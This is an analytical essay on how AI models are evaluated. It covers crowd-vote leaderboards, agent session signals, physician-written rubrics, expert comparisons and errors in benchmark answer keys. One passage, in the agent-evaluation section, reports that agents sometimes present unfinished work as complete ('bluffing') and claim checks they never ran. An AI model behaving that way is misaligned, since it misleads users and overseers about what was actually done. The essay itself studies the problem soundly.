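Arena leaves the factuality ranking off by default. It describes the ranking's checking as "very pedantic", which is one reason for the 25% weight. Arena argues that people would prefer a short answer that is entirely true to a long one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. That may be true of everyday chat, but the stakes are that high for the patient with two prescriptions, and often for people with expert questions.

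### The leaderboard at the end of 2026

Arena (2026) ranked 427 models from 9.2 million votes on its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026. The first model led the tenth by only 26 points, so it should win 53.7% of their head-to-head votes. The middle column of the table gives the mid-October scores and margins of error reported by IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The top ten models were then within 31 points of each other.

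| Model | Mid-October | 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | not ranked | 1527 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1525 ± 9 | 1520 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | not ranked | 1512 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | not ranked | 1512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 8 | 1507 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 1504 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1504 ± 3 | 1503 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | not ranked | 1502 |
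| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1501 ± 6 | 1502 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 1501 |

On LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) of 5 December, 43 points separated first place from ninth, compared with 25 in November 2026. Part of this narrowing has nothing to do with voters. The list grew from 280 models to 427, and the best ten of a larger field tend to be closer together. Six of the ten are also versions of Claude, which resemble one another.

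The vote scores of two of those versions are hard to reconcile with other measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. In October they had the same score, after 79,000 and 40,000 votes. With that many votes, the margins of error allow a difference of only about five points either way, so voters do rate the two about equally. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index. Epoch AI's *Models* gives Fable 5 a score of 163, while Opus 4.6 is not among the top ten models, the last of which scores 158. Opus 4.6 is therefore about five or more points behind on an index where only eight points separate first from tenth.

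The discrepancy is even larger for OpenAI's models, which take six of the top ten places on Epoch AI's list, including first, but none of the top fifteen on Arena's text leaderboard. Google's models hold Arena's first three places but are missing from Epoch's top ten. Developers can tune models for benchmarks too, and benchmarks include many mathematics and programming tasks that Arena's visitors seldom submit. Still, someone choosing a model for expert work would make a very different choice depending on which list they used.

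### Easy prompts as a rival explanation

The bunching could have a harmless cause. When all the leading models handle a request well, even a perfect judge would find little difference between their answers. Arena now presents the text leaderboard as a test of which model is best at "everyday chat", and someone who wants a polite email may gain nothing from Fable 5's additional ability.

The earlier arithmetic also fits this explanation. Suppose all voters can check the answers, but the two models' answers are equally good for 90% of the prompts. For the other 10%, voters prefer the better model 76% of the time. Overall, it gets 52.6% of the votes and leads by 18 points. Those are the same results as when all the prompts were hard and only a tenth of the voters could check, so nobody can tell the two cases apart using only the ratings.

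Arena's creative writing leaderboard, where the top ten models are within 35 points of each other, offers some support for the harmless explanation. Ordinary readers can judge most of what matters in a story or poem, so an inability to check answers probably doesn't explain why those scores are so close. The wider gaps on expert prompts also fit the harmless explanation, since those prompts are harder.

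Easy prompts can't fully explain the results, because about one in eight claims in the audited answers was false. They also wouldn't explain why the models voters like best tend to lose points for factuality. A less accurate model can rank higher only if voters miss its errors or care more about something else.

Some programming results are easier to check than others. In IT之家's October figures, the ten best models for building web pages ranged from 1813 to 1674, a span of 139 points. For coding questions on the text leaderboard, the top ten ranged from 1562 to 1540, a span of 22 points. These gaps predict that the first model should beat the tenth 69% of the time for web pages but only 53% for coding questions. IT之家 warns readers not to compare scores across leaderboards, but the predicted vote shares are at least roughly comparable. People can open a finished web page and try the buttons,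 while the quality of an answer about code is much harder to see. However, building a page is also a longer task with more opportunities to fail, so the models may really differ more there.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know which answers were right. Domain experts could grade both answers in 1,000 recent contests between the two models without seeing the votes. If easy prompts are the cause, then on the numbers above the experts should find a real difference in about 100 contests, and voters should have picked the better answer in about 76 of those. If the cause is that voters can't check the answers, the experts should find a real difference in nearly all 1,000, and voters should have picked the better answer in only about 526. Even a rough study could tell these results apart.

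Voters with and without training in the subject could judge the same contests. If both answers are good, the two groups should split in much the same way. If only the trained voters favour one answer, and the experts agree with them, the untrained voters are probably missing something. Arena could also start by reporting, for the contests it has already audited, how people voted when one answer's claims held up and the other's did not.

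### From votes to whole sessions

Arena dropped pairwise votes for its newest kind of ranking, Agent Arena, which it launched in June 2026. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they work as agents, meaning systems that carry out a job in many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. Arena (2026) explains that agents' tasks have become more varied and complex, which makes them increasingly hard to evaluate.

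A fair vote between two agents would take a lot of work, because the user would have to supervise the same job twice and inspect both results, each of which might be a program, a spreadsheet or a folder of documents. In one week, the average session involved about 16 tool uses, and nearly a third of sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of text for the model to process, roughly the length of a novel.

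Agent Arena instead gives each user one agent and records what happens. At its launch it used five signals:

- whether the user finally marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from an error on the command line
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

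Arena randomly assigns a model to each session, so no model gets more than its share of hard tasks except by chance. For each signal, Arena compares a model's sessions with a baseline that usually weights all models equally. If users approved 60% of a model's tasks and the baseline were 52%, the model would score 8 points on that signal. The model's headline score is its average across the signals. The method can also test other parts of an agent, such as its instructions or tools, though the first leaderboard varied only the model.

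This design gives up the direct comparison that helped Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers notice incoherent stories, but it collects evidence that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. For example, a failed command is evidence even if the user has never seen a command line.

Turning such events into a fair score has been difficult, though. According to Arena, the original signal for handling corrections gave a model more chances to pass if it made more mistakes, and gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time. Arena changed this on 30 September. Two weeks later it replaced the signal for command-line errors, because its rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed some real failures. The new signal uses a language model to identify failures.

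Users' verdicts can also conflict with the technical signals. In IT之家's October figures, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest in the top ten on praise against complaints and was among the best on confirmed success and response to corrections, but it ranked only seventh overall. If the headline score was still a plain average of five signals, Argon's two technical signals must have added up to about −22 points, while those of the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, added up to about +15. Argon's users may have overlooked sloppy work, or they may have been right not to care about a few failed commands on the way to a good result.

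Session signals seem to separate models more than votes do. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the next model by 107 points but ranked only eighth on the text leaderboard. Index points are on their own scale and aren't equivalent to rating points, and a large lead may partly reflect which signals Arena chose.

Three of the five original signals still depend on what the user notices. Someone who asks for a financial model and gets a tidy spreadsheet with a wrong formula may approve it, praise it and download it. Arena found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October it added an Alignment Index to measure such behaviour across 90,000 sessions. It reported that even leading models sometimes claim to have made checks they never performed, and a user who believes them has no reason to press the disapprove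 button.

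## From 2025: domain experts take over the grading

Someone who builds financial models for a living would probably find the wrong formula in that tidy spreadsheet. But when Arena's founders asked experts to grade chatbots, almost all declined for lack of time. In 2025, OpenAI paid hundreds of professionals for this kind of work, and other companies hired experts too. Some wrote down in advance what a good answer should contain, while others compared finished pieces of work, much as Arena's voters do.

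### Physicians write the criteria and a model applies them

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations in which a model has to write a reply. HTN reported in *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) that 262 physicians practising across 60 countries helped build it, and that each conversation has its own rubric. The National Law Review counts 48,562 different criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The model replies to a patient or another member of the public in some conversations and to a health professional in others.

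Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. An answer's score is

(points earned − points lost)/(all the points an answer could earn)

Suppose physicians had written the following rubric for the methotrexate question, and a model gave an answer that was mostly good.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to ask her prescriber or pharmacist about the combination | +7 | yes |
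| Names bone marrow suppression as the danger | +5 | yes |
| Lists warning signs to look out for | +3 | yes |
| Says that another antibiotic may suit her better | +5 | no |
| Says she can start the trimethoprim while she waits for a reply | −8 | yes |

The positive criteria are worth 20 points. The answer earns 15 and loses 8 for the harmful statement, so it scores 7/20, or 35%. Without that penalty, it would have scored 75%. But a safe answer that said only "ask your pharmacist before you start" would also score 35%, so the total doesn't show whether an answer is thin or dangerous. Separate scores for different kinds of criteria could show this. The Decoder's article *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists accuracy and completeness among HealthBench's five categories.

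A language model, GPT-4.1, reads each new model's answers in place of the physicians and decides which criteria they meet. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. The criteria can be reused like an answer key, so OpenAI needed the physicians' knowledge only once, and anyone can now grade another model for the price of the computing time.

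The Decoder also reported that GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored higher than physicians who wrote their own answers. In September 2024, physicians could still improve older models' answers by editing them, but by April 2025 the newer models' unedited answers scored higher than the physicians' own. These scores are weaker evidence of good advice than they seem, partly because GPT-4.1 was grading its own answers. The scoring also favors models that cover everything over a doctor who writes three sound sentences and leaves most of ten criteria unmet.

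A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers work that clinicians do themselves. Becker's described it in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* as a test of consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In the results OpenAI published with *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, Astra scored 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.5%. Astra also scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, so the physicians' criteria leave much more room for improvement, unless some of the missing points come from criteria that good doctors would dispute.

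### How GDPval chose its tasks and graders

A rubric works best when its author can foresee what a good answer will contain, which is harder for a sales presentation or an engineering drawing. For work of this kind, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), all of whom worked at OpenAI, had professionals compare a model's finished product with one made by a person in *GDPval*.

GDPval is named after gross domestic product, which also guided the choice of tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From these they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, private detectives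 and concierges.

They then recruited people who had at least four years' experience in one of these occupations and averaged 14. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and roughly one in ten did. These professionals turned work from their own careers into 1,320 tasks. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn rough notes and screenshots into an illustrated guide for managing reservations. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and half of those take a professional five hours or more.

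To grade a model, Patwardhan and colleagues gave its work and the professional's version to another person from the same occupation, along with the original request and any reference files. The grader ranked the two versions without knowing who had made which, and explained the choice in writing. Each model attempted every public task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. They report that a comparison took over an hour on average.

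The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but left the style and content of the work unchanged. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong views about AI could have let these clues affect their grades.

The grading times also give a rare measurement of how much easier checking is than doing. The first time graders saw a task, they needed 109 minutes on average, while making the product took a professional 404 minutes. (The 404 minutes rest on the task writers' own estimates, which other experts reviewed.) If a professional lets a model try once, checks the result and redoes the job when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

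*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to check, *H* the time to do the job by hand, and *w* the share of attempts that are good enough. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than people, but its *w* was only 39%. The expected time is then about 5 + 109 + 246 = 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. With GPT-4o, whose *w* was 12.5%, people would have been faster without the model. When the model itself takes almost no time, checking its work pays off only if *w* is above *R*/*H*, or about 27%.

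### What the professionals preferred

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores then rose quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues' poster for a 2026 conference lists the top model at about 74%, and OpenAI published even higher scores in *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Model | Wins or ties against the professional |
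|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra no longer include GDPval, so the newest models can't be placed on this scale from those tables.

The "wins or ties" score overstates how well a model does because it counts ties as wins. A model that wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40% would score 60%, although it loses more often than it wins. The poster treats 50% as parity, but a model with that score loses half of its comparisons and, if there are any ties, wins fewer than half. Epoch AI shows wins alone by default for this benchmark. The choice of measure matters less for GPT-5.5, which lost only 15.1% of its comparisons and so won more often than it lost unless nearly 70% of its comparisons were ties.

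According to the graders' written reasons, models lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, for example by leaving out a section or delivering the wrong type of file. Graders reported factual errors in only 2.2% to 3.4% of the samples, depending on the model. The work may have been accurate, but graders can only report the errors they find. All the listed reasons together apply to at most 15% of Claude Opus 4.1's work, which lost about 52% of its comparisons, so they leave most of its losses unexplained.

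An ordinary user might also notice a missing section, so part of the graders' hour went into checks that don't require 14 years in the job. Presentation also mattered. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the time when the product was plain text, but 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint slides. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. Plain-text tasks come from a different mix of occupations, so the format alone may not explain the gap. A sales manager is right to care whether slides look professional, but these results are a reason not to treat an expert's preference as a judgment of correctness.

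A loss can also mean very different things. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5 should have won. In about 29%, they described the work as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% where using it could have done serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts all these losses the same. HealthBench's negative points are better because a physician can deduct more points for a dangerous statement than for a dull one.

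### The format and the grader's knowledge

GDPval uses the same pairwise comparison as Arena, but domain experts make it instead of the public. Public voting can fail because too few voters know the subject, though critics sometimes blame the format. The right answer about methotrexate lost with 48% of the votes when a fifth of the voters could recognise it. On the same ballot, it would get 87% if four fifths could, as might be true of a group of pharmacists.

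Karpinska and colleagues gave crowd workers a simple rubric of four qualities, but the rubric alone didn't make them good judges. A rubric brings expert knowledge into the grading only if experts write that knowledge into it, as physicians did for HealthBench.

The Allen Institute for AI and university researchers launched SciArena in 2025, with scientists as the voters. A researcher asks a question about the scientific literature, compares two models' answers with their references, and votes. About a hundred researchers had cast more than 13,000 votes by the launch, and the site turns votes into Elo-style ratings as Arena does. The references make checking easier, since a voter can open a paper and see whether it supports the claim. But researchers also ask about things they haven't read yet, and a biochemist asking about a neighbouring subfield may be closer to an ordinary user than to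 an expert.

### Lawyers try both methods

An experiment can separate the effect of the grading format from that of the grader's knowledge by keeping the experts the same and changing only the format. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 51 practising American lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. They graded answers to 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as redrafting a clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for jurors.

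Comparing the methods requires an independent standard of which answer is better. Yang and colleagues created one by telling a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write each answer at one of three levels: excellent, good or intermediate. The levels differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience thought the differences realistically reflected the variation in junior lawyers' work.

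For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level and either compared the three in pairs or scored each with a rubric that other legal experts had written. This gave 1,530 pairwise judgements and 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level came out ahead in a single judgement | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
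| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlation is 1 when the three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. It averages zero for random orders, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

The difference looks much larger in the second row than in the first because pooling magnifies it. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. With that many, the majority will be right about 93% of the time if each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because Yang and colleagues average the rubric scores instead of counting majorities. In a single comparison, lawyers picked the supposedly worse answer about a third of the time.

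On its face, the experiment shows that pairwise comparison is more accurate and cheaper than rubric scoring. Yang and colleagues value most of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour, so a typical comparison costs $4 and a rubric score about $10. For lawyers from large firms, at $1,000 an hour, the figures are $32 and $79.

The difficulty is that the better answers were almost always longer. Always picking the longer answer would have identified the intended winner 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. To test how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answer in 300 pairs so that it was longer than the excellent one, then asked lawyers who had judged the original pairs to judge again. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

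To separate the two influences, they assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If *L* is the effect of length and *Q* is the effect of everything else, in percentage points,

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

which gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage, and with equal lengths they would have won about 57% of the time. The 95% interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the lawyers' ability to recognise the intended quality apart from length could be anywhere from almost nothing to quite substantial.

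This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may be better because it covers an exception that the shorter one misses, and asking for more words may have improved the weaker answers. But 57% is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, and the two figures aren't directly comparable, since they cover different sets of pairs and length may have helped the rubric scores too. This evidence is too weak to show that comparison is more accurate for judging legal work.

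The lawyers may have saved some of the time by skimming. By the third comparison a lawyer had already seen all the answers, which would lower the median time even without skimming. But the two answers in a typical pair differed in length by about 600 words, and most people would need more than two minutes to read that many. GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers may have relied on shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers had done with much simpler questions.

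Separating the levels with these rubrics was also harder than the table suggests. Answers at two different levels received the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. The rubrics mostly listed what a memo should contain, while the levels differed in qualities such as nuance and judgement, so an answer could mention every required clause and still be shallow. Different rubrics might have worked better, but even these show a developer which clause the model keeps leaving out, which a comparison doesn't.

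The advantage of pairwise comparison was smallest among the most senior lawyers. This suggests that the method does not work mainly by drawing on long experience that nobody can put into a list.

### Rubrics for other professions

HealthBench's approach has spread to other professions. PRBench (2025) covers high-stakes professional reasoning, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a benchmark whose criteria come from professional standards such as statutes and financial guidelines. ProfBench (2025) uses criteria from people with doctorates in physics and chemistry and from business-school graduates in finance and consulting.

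HealthBench uses small yes-or-no items, while Chen and colleagues describe PRBench's criteria as separate dimensions of quality. Yes-or-no items are easier for a model to apply, but a dimension such as "judgement" may cover more of what the lawyers' rubrics missed.

Many professional tests are private. Harvey, a legal software company, built BigLaw Bench with former lawyers from large firms, and Yang and colleagues published only the 30 tasks they used. They found that the other benchmarks in which experts assess legal work, including those from Thomson Reuters and Vals AI, were also largely closed to outsiders. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of models' training data but also prevents other lawyers from checking whether the criteria are sensible.

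### A market for experts

Companies that had hired large numbers of general annotators began to look for specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 of the people who labelled data for its chatbot Grok. The company said it was cutting back on general tutors and would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. Their work was mainly for training rather than public benchmarks, but the reasoning is similar, since a generalist who doesn't know tax law can't correct a mistake in a tax calculation.

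Pay varies widely between professions. GDPval's contributors earned at least $40 an hour, and more if their occupation or experience commanded a higher rate. Of JudgmentBench's lawyers, 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies expert data, and 11 worked at two large firms and took part unpaid as a public service. The $125 and $1,000 an hour are estimates of the value of the lawyers' time, not actual pay. At those rates, the 242 hours of grading were worth about $48,500.

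Paying experts brings back some of the problems of paying crowd workers. OpenAI occasionally offered GDPval's contributors bonuses to speed up the work. It also monitored how long they took and had reviewers flag low-effort submissions, which suggests that it did not assume professionals would always read carefully.

### Cost, sample size and who sets the test

At $40 an hour, the 1,980 comparisons for one model on GDPval would cost at least $79,000. A large developer can easily afford this for an important release, but a university would struggle to test ten models. At the same rate, Arena's 9.2 million votes would have cost over $360 million if each had taken an hour.

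Expert grading needs far fewer judgements, though. In the earlier illustration, where only a tenth of the voters could check the answers and the rest voted at random, one expert's grade was worth about a hundred public votes. When only specialists can check an answer, paying one $40 for an hour may be cheaper than collecting public votes.

Small samples are a more serious limitation when people read detailed results from them. On 220 tasks, the margin of error is up to about seven points either way for a score near 50%, and up to about five for one near 85%. A two-point difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 does better professional work. With only five public tasks per occupation, a model's score for lawyers or nurses alone could be off by as much as 40 points if some tasks suit it much better than others. More graders per task would not solve this,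 because it takes more tasks to represent an occupation.

The tasks are also narrower than the jobs. GDPval leaves out physical work, conversations with colleagues, proprietary software, and anything that needs confidential information. JudgmentBench leaves out family law, criminal law, and live negotiation. GDPval also states its requests unusually clearly, and graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, so that it had to work out more of the context itself. Beating a professional on GDPval therefore means producing a better document from a good brief, which is still a large part of many people's work.

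Developers also pay for many of these tests. For HealthBench, OpenAI chose the conversations, the grading model and which results to publish, then announced that its own models had beaten doctors. The German technology news site heise online noted in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* that several benchmarks in the launch tables lacked figures for competing models. Even a fair test can help the company that designed it, because its researchers know better than anyone what earns a high score.

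Several facts ease the concern that OpenAI's benchmarks favour its own models. A rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first in OpenAI's original GDPval results. OpenAI has published the 220 tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute documents a separate implementation of *HealthBench* that others can run. In *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher who works on MedHELM, another medical benchmark, told Fierce Healthcare that physician-written criteria were "a very good way to do such evaluations". Publishing the tasks lets outsiders repeat the test, but it also lets developers train on them. Ideally, someone without a model to sell would pay new professionals to write fresh tasks and grade the answers.

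## 2025 to 2026: where the experts' own checking runs out

Even carefully chosen professionals don't always agree with each other. In GDPval, two people from the same occupation agreed about a model's work only about 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since two lawyers can prefer different memos. The rest is more worrying, because at least one expert has missed something.

### Agreement and luck

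*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same rate for long research reports. AI systems wrote pairs of reports on subjects from law to the arts, and at least three experts from a pool of 16 judged which report was better in each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and 57.8% of the pairs got a unanimous verdict. The experts needed a master's degree and the ability to read a long report critically. Lv and colleagues rotated them across questions, so a report about law may well have gone to someone with no legal training.

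Part of the 71.4% is luck, because two people who toss coins over which report is better will agree half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With *p* at 71.4% and *c* at 50%, kappa is 0.214/0.5, or 0.428.

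The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are good. Suppose two pharmacists check the same 100 answers about medicines, and each approves 90. They give the same verdict on 86. But if each had picked 10 answers to reject at random, they would have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Each pharmacist rejected 10 answers, but they had only 3 of these in common. If each had approved half the answers, agreeing on 86 would have given a kappa of 0.72.

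Disagreement also limits what anyone can learn from the verdicts. Lv and colleagues treated the majority verdict on each pair as correct and trained an automatic grader to predict it. They call 71.4% a "practical upper bound" on such a grader's accuracy, but the real limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

At one extreme, all the experts would agree on 43% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two of them would then agree 71.4% of the time. Even an ideal grader would match only half of the majority labels on the remaining pairs, so it would match 71.4% overall. At the other extreme, every expert has an 83% chance, on every pair, of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two of them would again agree 71.4% of the time, but a majority of three would choose the generally preferred report 92% of the time, so an ideal grader could match 92% of the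 labels. The true limit is somewhere between 71.4% and 92%. Hiring more experts per pair would raise it in the second case but not in the first.

### Taste and fact

Most of the disagreement in this study was probably about taste. Before the experts saw the reports, Lv and colleagues had removed those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, and kept the two best for each question. Kappa was highest for law (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). If chance agreement was 50% in every subject, experts disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs in law and a third in the arts.

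A split vote accurately reflects experts' views when half of them want a short report and half want a thorough one. But when two pharmacists disagree about whether trimethoprim is safe with methotrexate, one of them is wrong. Asking graders to mark errors separately from their preferences would show where they disagree about facts.

### Experts on their own questions

If experts disagree because they know too little about the exact question, they should agree more on questions closer to their own work. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied how close the questions were to the experts' work. They paid five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to compare AI-written reports on computer science questions. The experts ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes.

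In the first part of the study, Hwang and colleagues assigned the questions at random and had two experts rank each set of reports. The two agreed on 55.0% of the pairs. This is lower than in the study by Lv and colleagues partly because it counts as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Without that penalty, agreement was 82.9%. (The paper says that it gave half credit in these cases, but half credit could not have raised 55.0% above 77.5%. It presumably gave full credit, which would mean that the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of the pairs.)

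How often experts agreed also depended on which AI systems they compared. They agreed 73.1% of the time on two systems of very different quality, but only 55.3% of the time on the two best, which were close in quality. Agreement should therefore fall as leading models become more alike, even if experts are just as careful.

In the second part, experts chose questions in or near their own field and judged reports on them. In the third, they wrote questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judged the answers. Only one expert judged the answers to each of these questions, so the study doesn't show whether specialists agree with each other more. It measured how often they agreed with an AI grader instead. In both parts, the experts also rated specific qualities of each report, such as whether its passages were relevant and its citations supported its claims.

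| Questions | Pairs of reports | AI grader agreed on the better report | On relevance | On support from citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 600 | 51.6% | not rated | not rated |
| In or near the expert's field | 60 | 65.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Written by the expert | 75 | 57.3% | 54.7% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI grader judges more like a researcher from a neighbouring field than like a specialist. They may be right, but the samples are too small to establish this. The AI grader agreed with the experts on 39 of 60 pairs in one setting and 43 of 75 in the other. The difference of 7.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because each ranking of three reports supplied three of the pairs. The two settings also differed in their questions and in one of the AI systems. On relevance, the grader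 agreed more with the specialists, which doesn't fit the conclusion well.

In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues returned to 151 cases in which an expert and the AI grader had disagreed about whether part of a report was relevant, and showed the expert the AI's reasoning where it was available. Experts stood by their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, whether or not they had written the question. Those who had not written it more often switched to the AI's verdict, while those who had written it more often called the disagreement subjective. This pattern was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 cases as independent, although they came from 20 reports and at most five people. People who know less about a topic may be easier to persuade, or they may have had more mistakes to correct. Nobody established which verdicts were right, so the study can't distinguish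 between these explanations.

The experts also weighted the criteria differently. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings for relevance and completeness, while another's depended much more on whether citations supported the claims. Experts could differ like this even if they all knew the subject perfectly. The instructions for a benchmark of facts should therefore specify how much each criterion counts. For a product that serves many kinds of researchers, it makes more sense to report the differences than to average them.

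### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

An answer key avoids such disputes by setting the correct answer in advance, but the people who write it can also make mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, assembled it with many outside contributors.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, published an audit of Humanity's Last Exam. It had a search agent called Crow and independent specialists check the official answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions against the published literature (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. The experts who originally reviewed the questions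 had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

This lack of time did more damage because the organisers wanted questions that leading models could not answer. A question with a wrong answer key almost always meets that requirement, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 70% of the sound ones. The filter then keeps 285 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 15%, and it will rise further as models improve.

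Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded to the audit in a revision of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. They estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions and on about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough. The number of experts who have to object may therefore explain much of the difference from FutureHouse's 30%. FutureHouse also measured something different, conflict with published papers, and a paper can contradict a correct answer if the paper is wrong or describes slightly different conditions. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, and Phan and colleagues announced a new edition called HLE-Rolling.

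The most thorough check so far comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on the benchmark. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists judge every question, answer and worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, so the team could see where the models' answers kept differing from the key. In-house experts then decided on each question. If a question seemed repairable, two outside teams separately proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them.

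| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% figure overstates the share of wrong answers, because some questions needed corrections only to the worked solution, which graders don't use. The models' scores allow a better estimate. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.0 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all the text-only questions, it rose by 9.95 points. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the wording or answer that could have affected a score.

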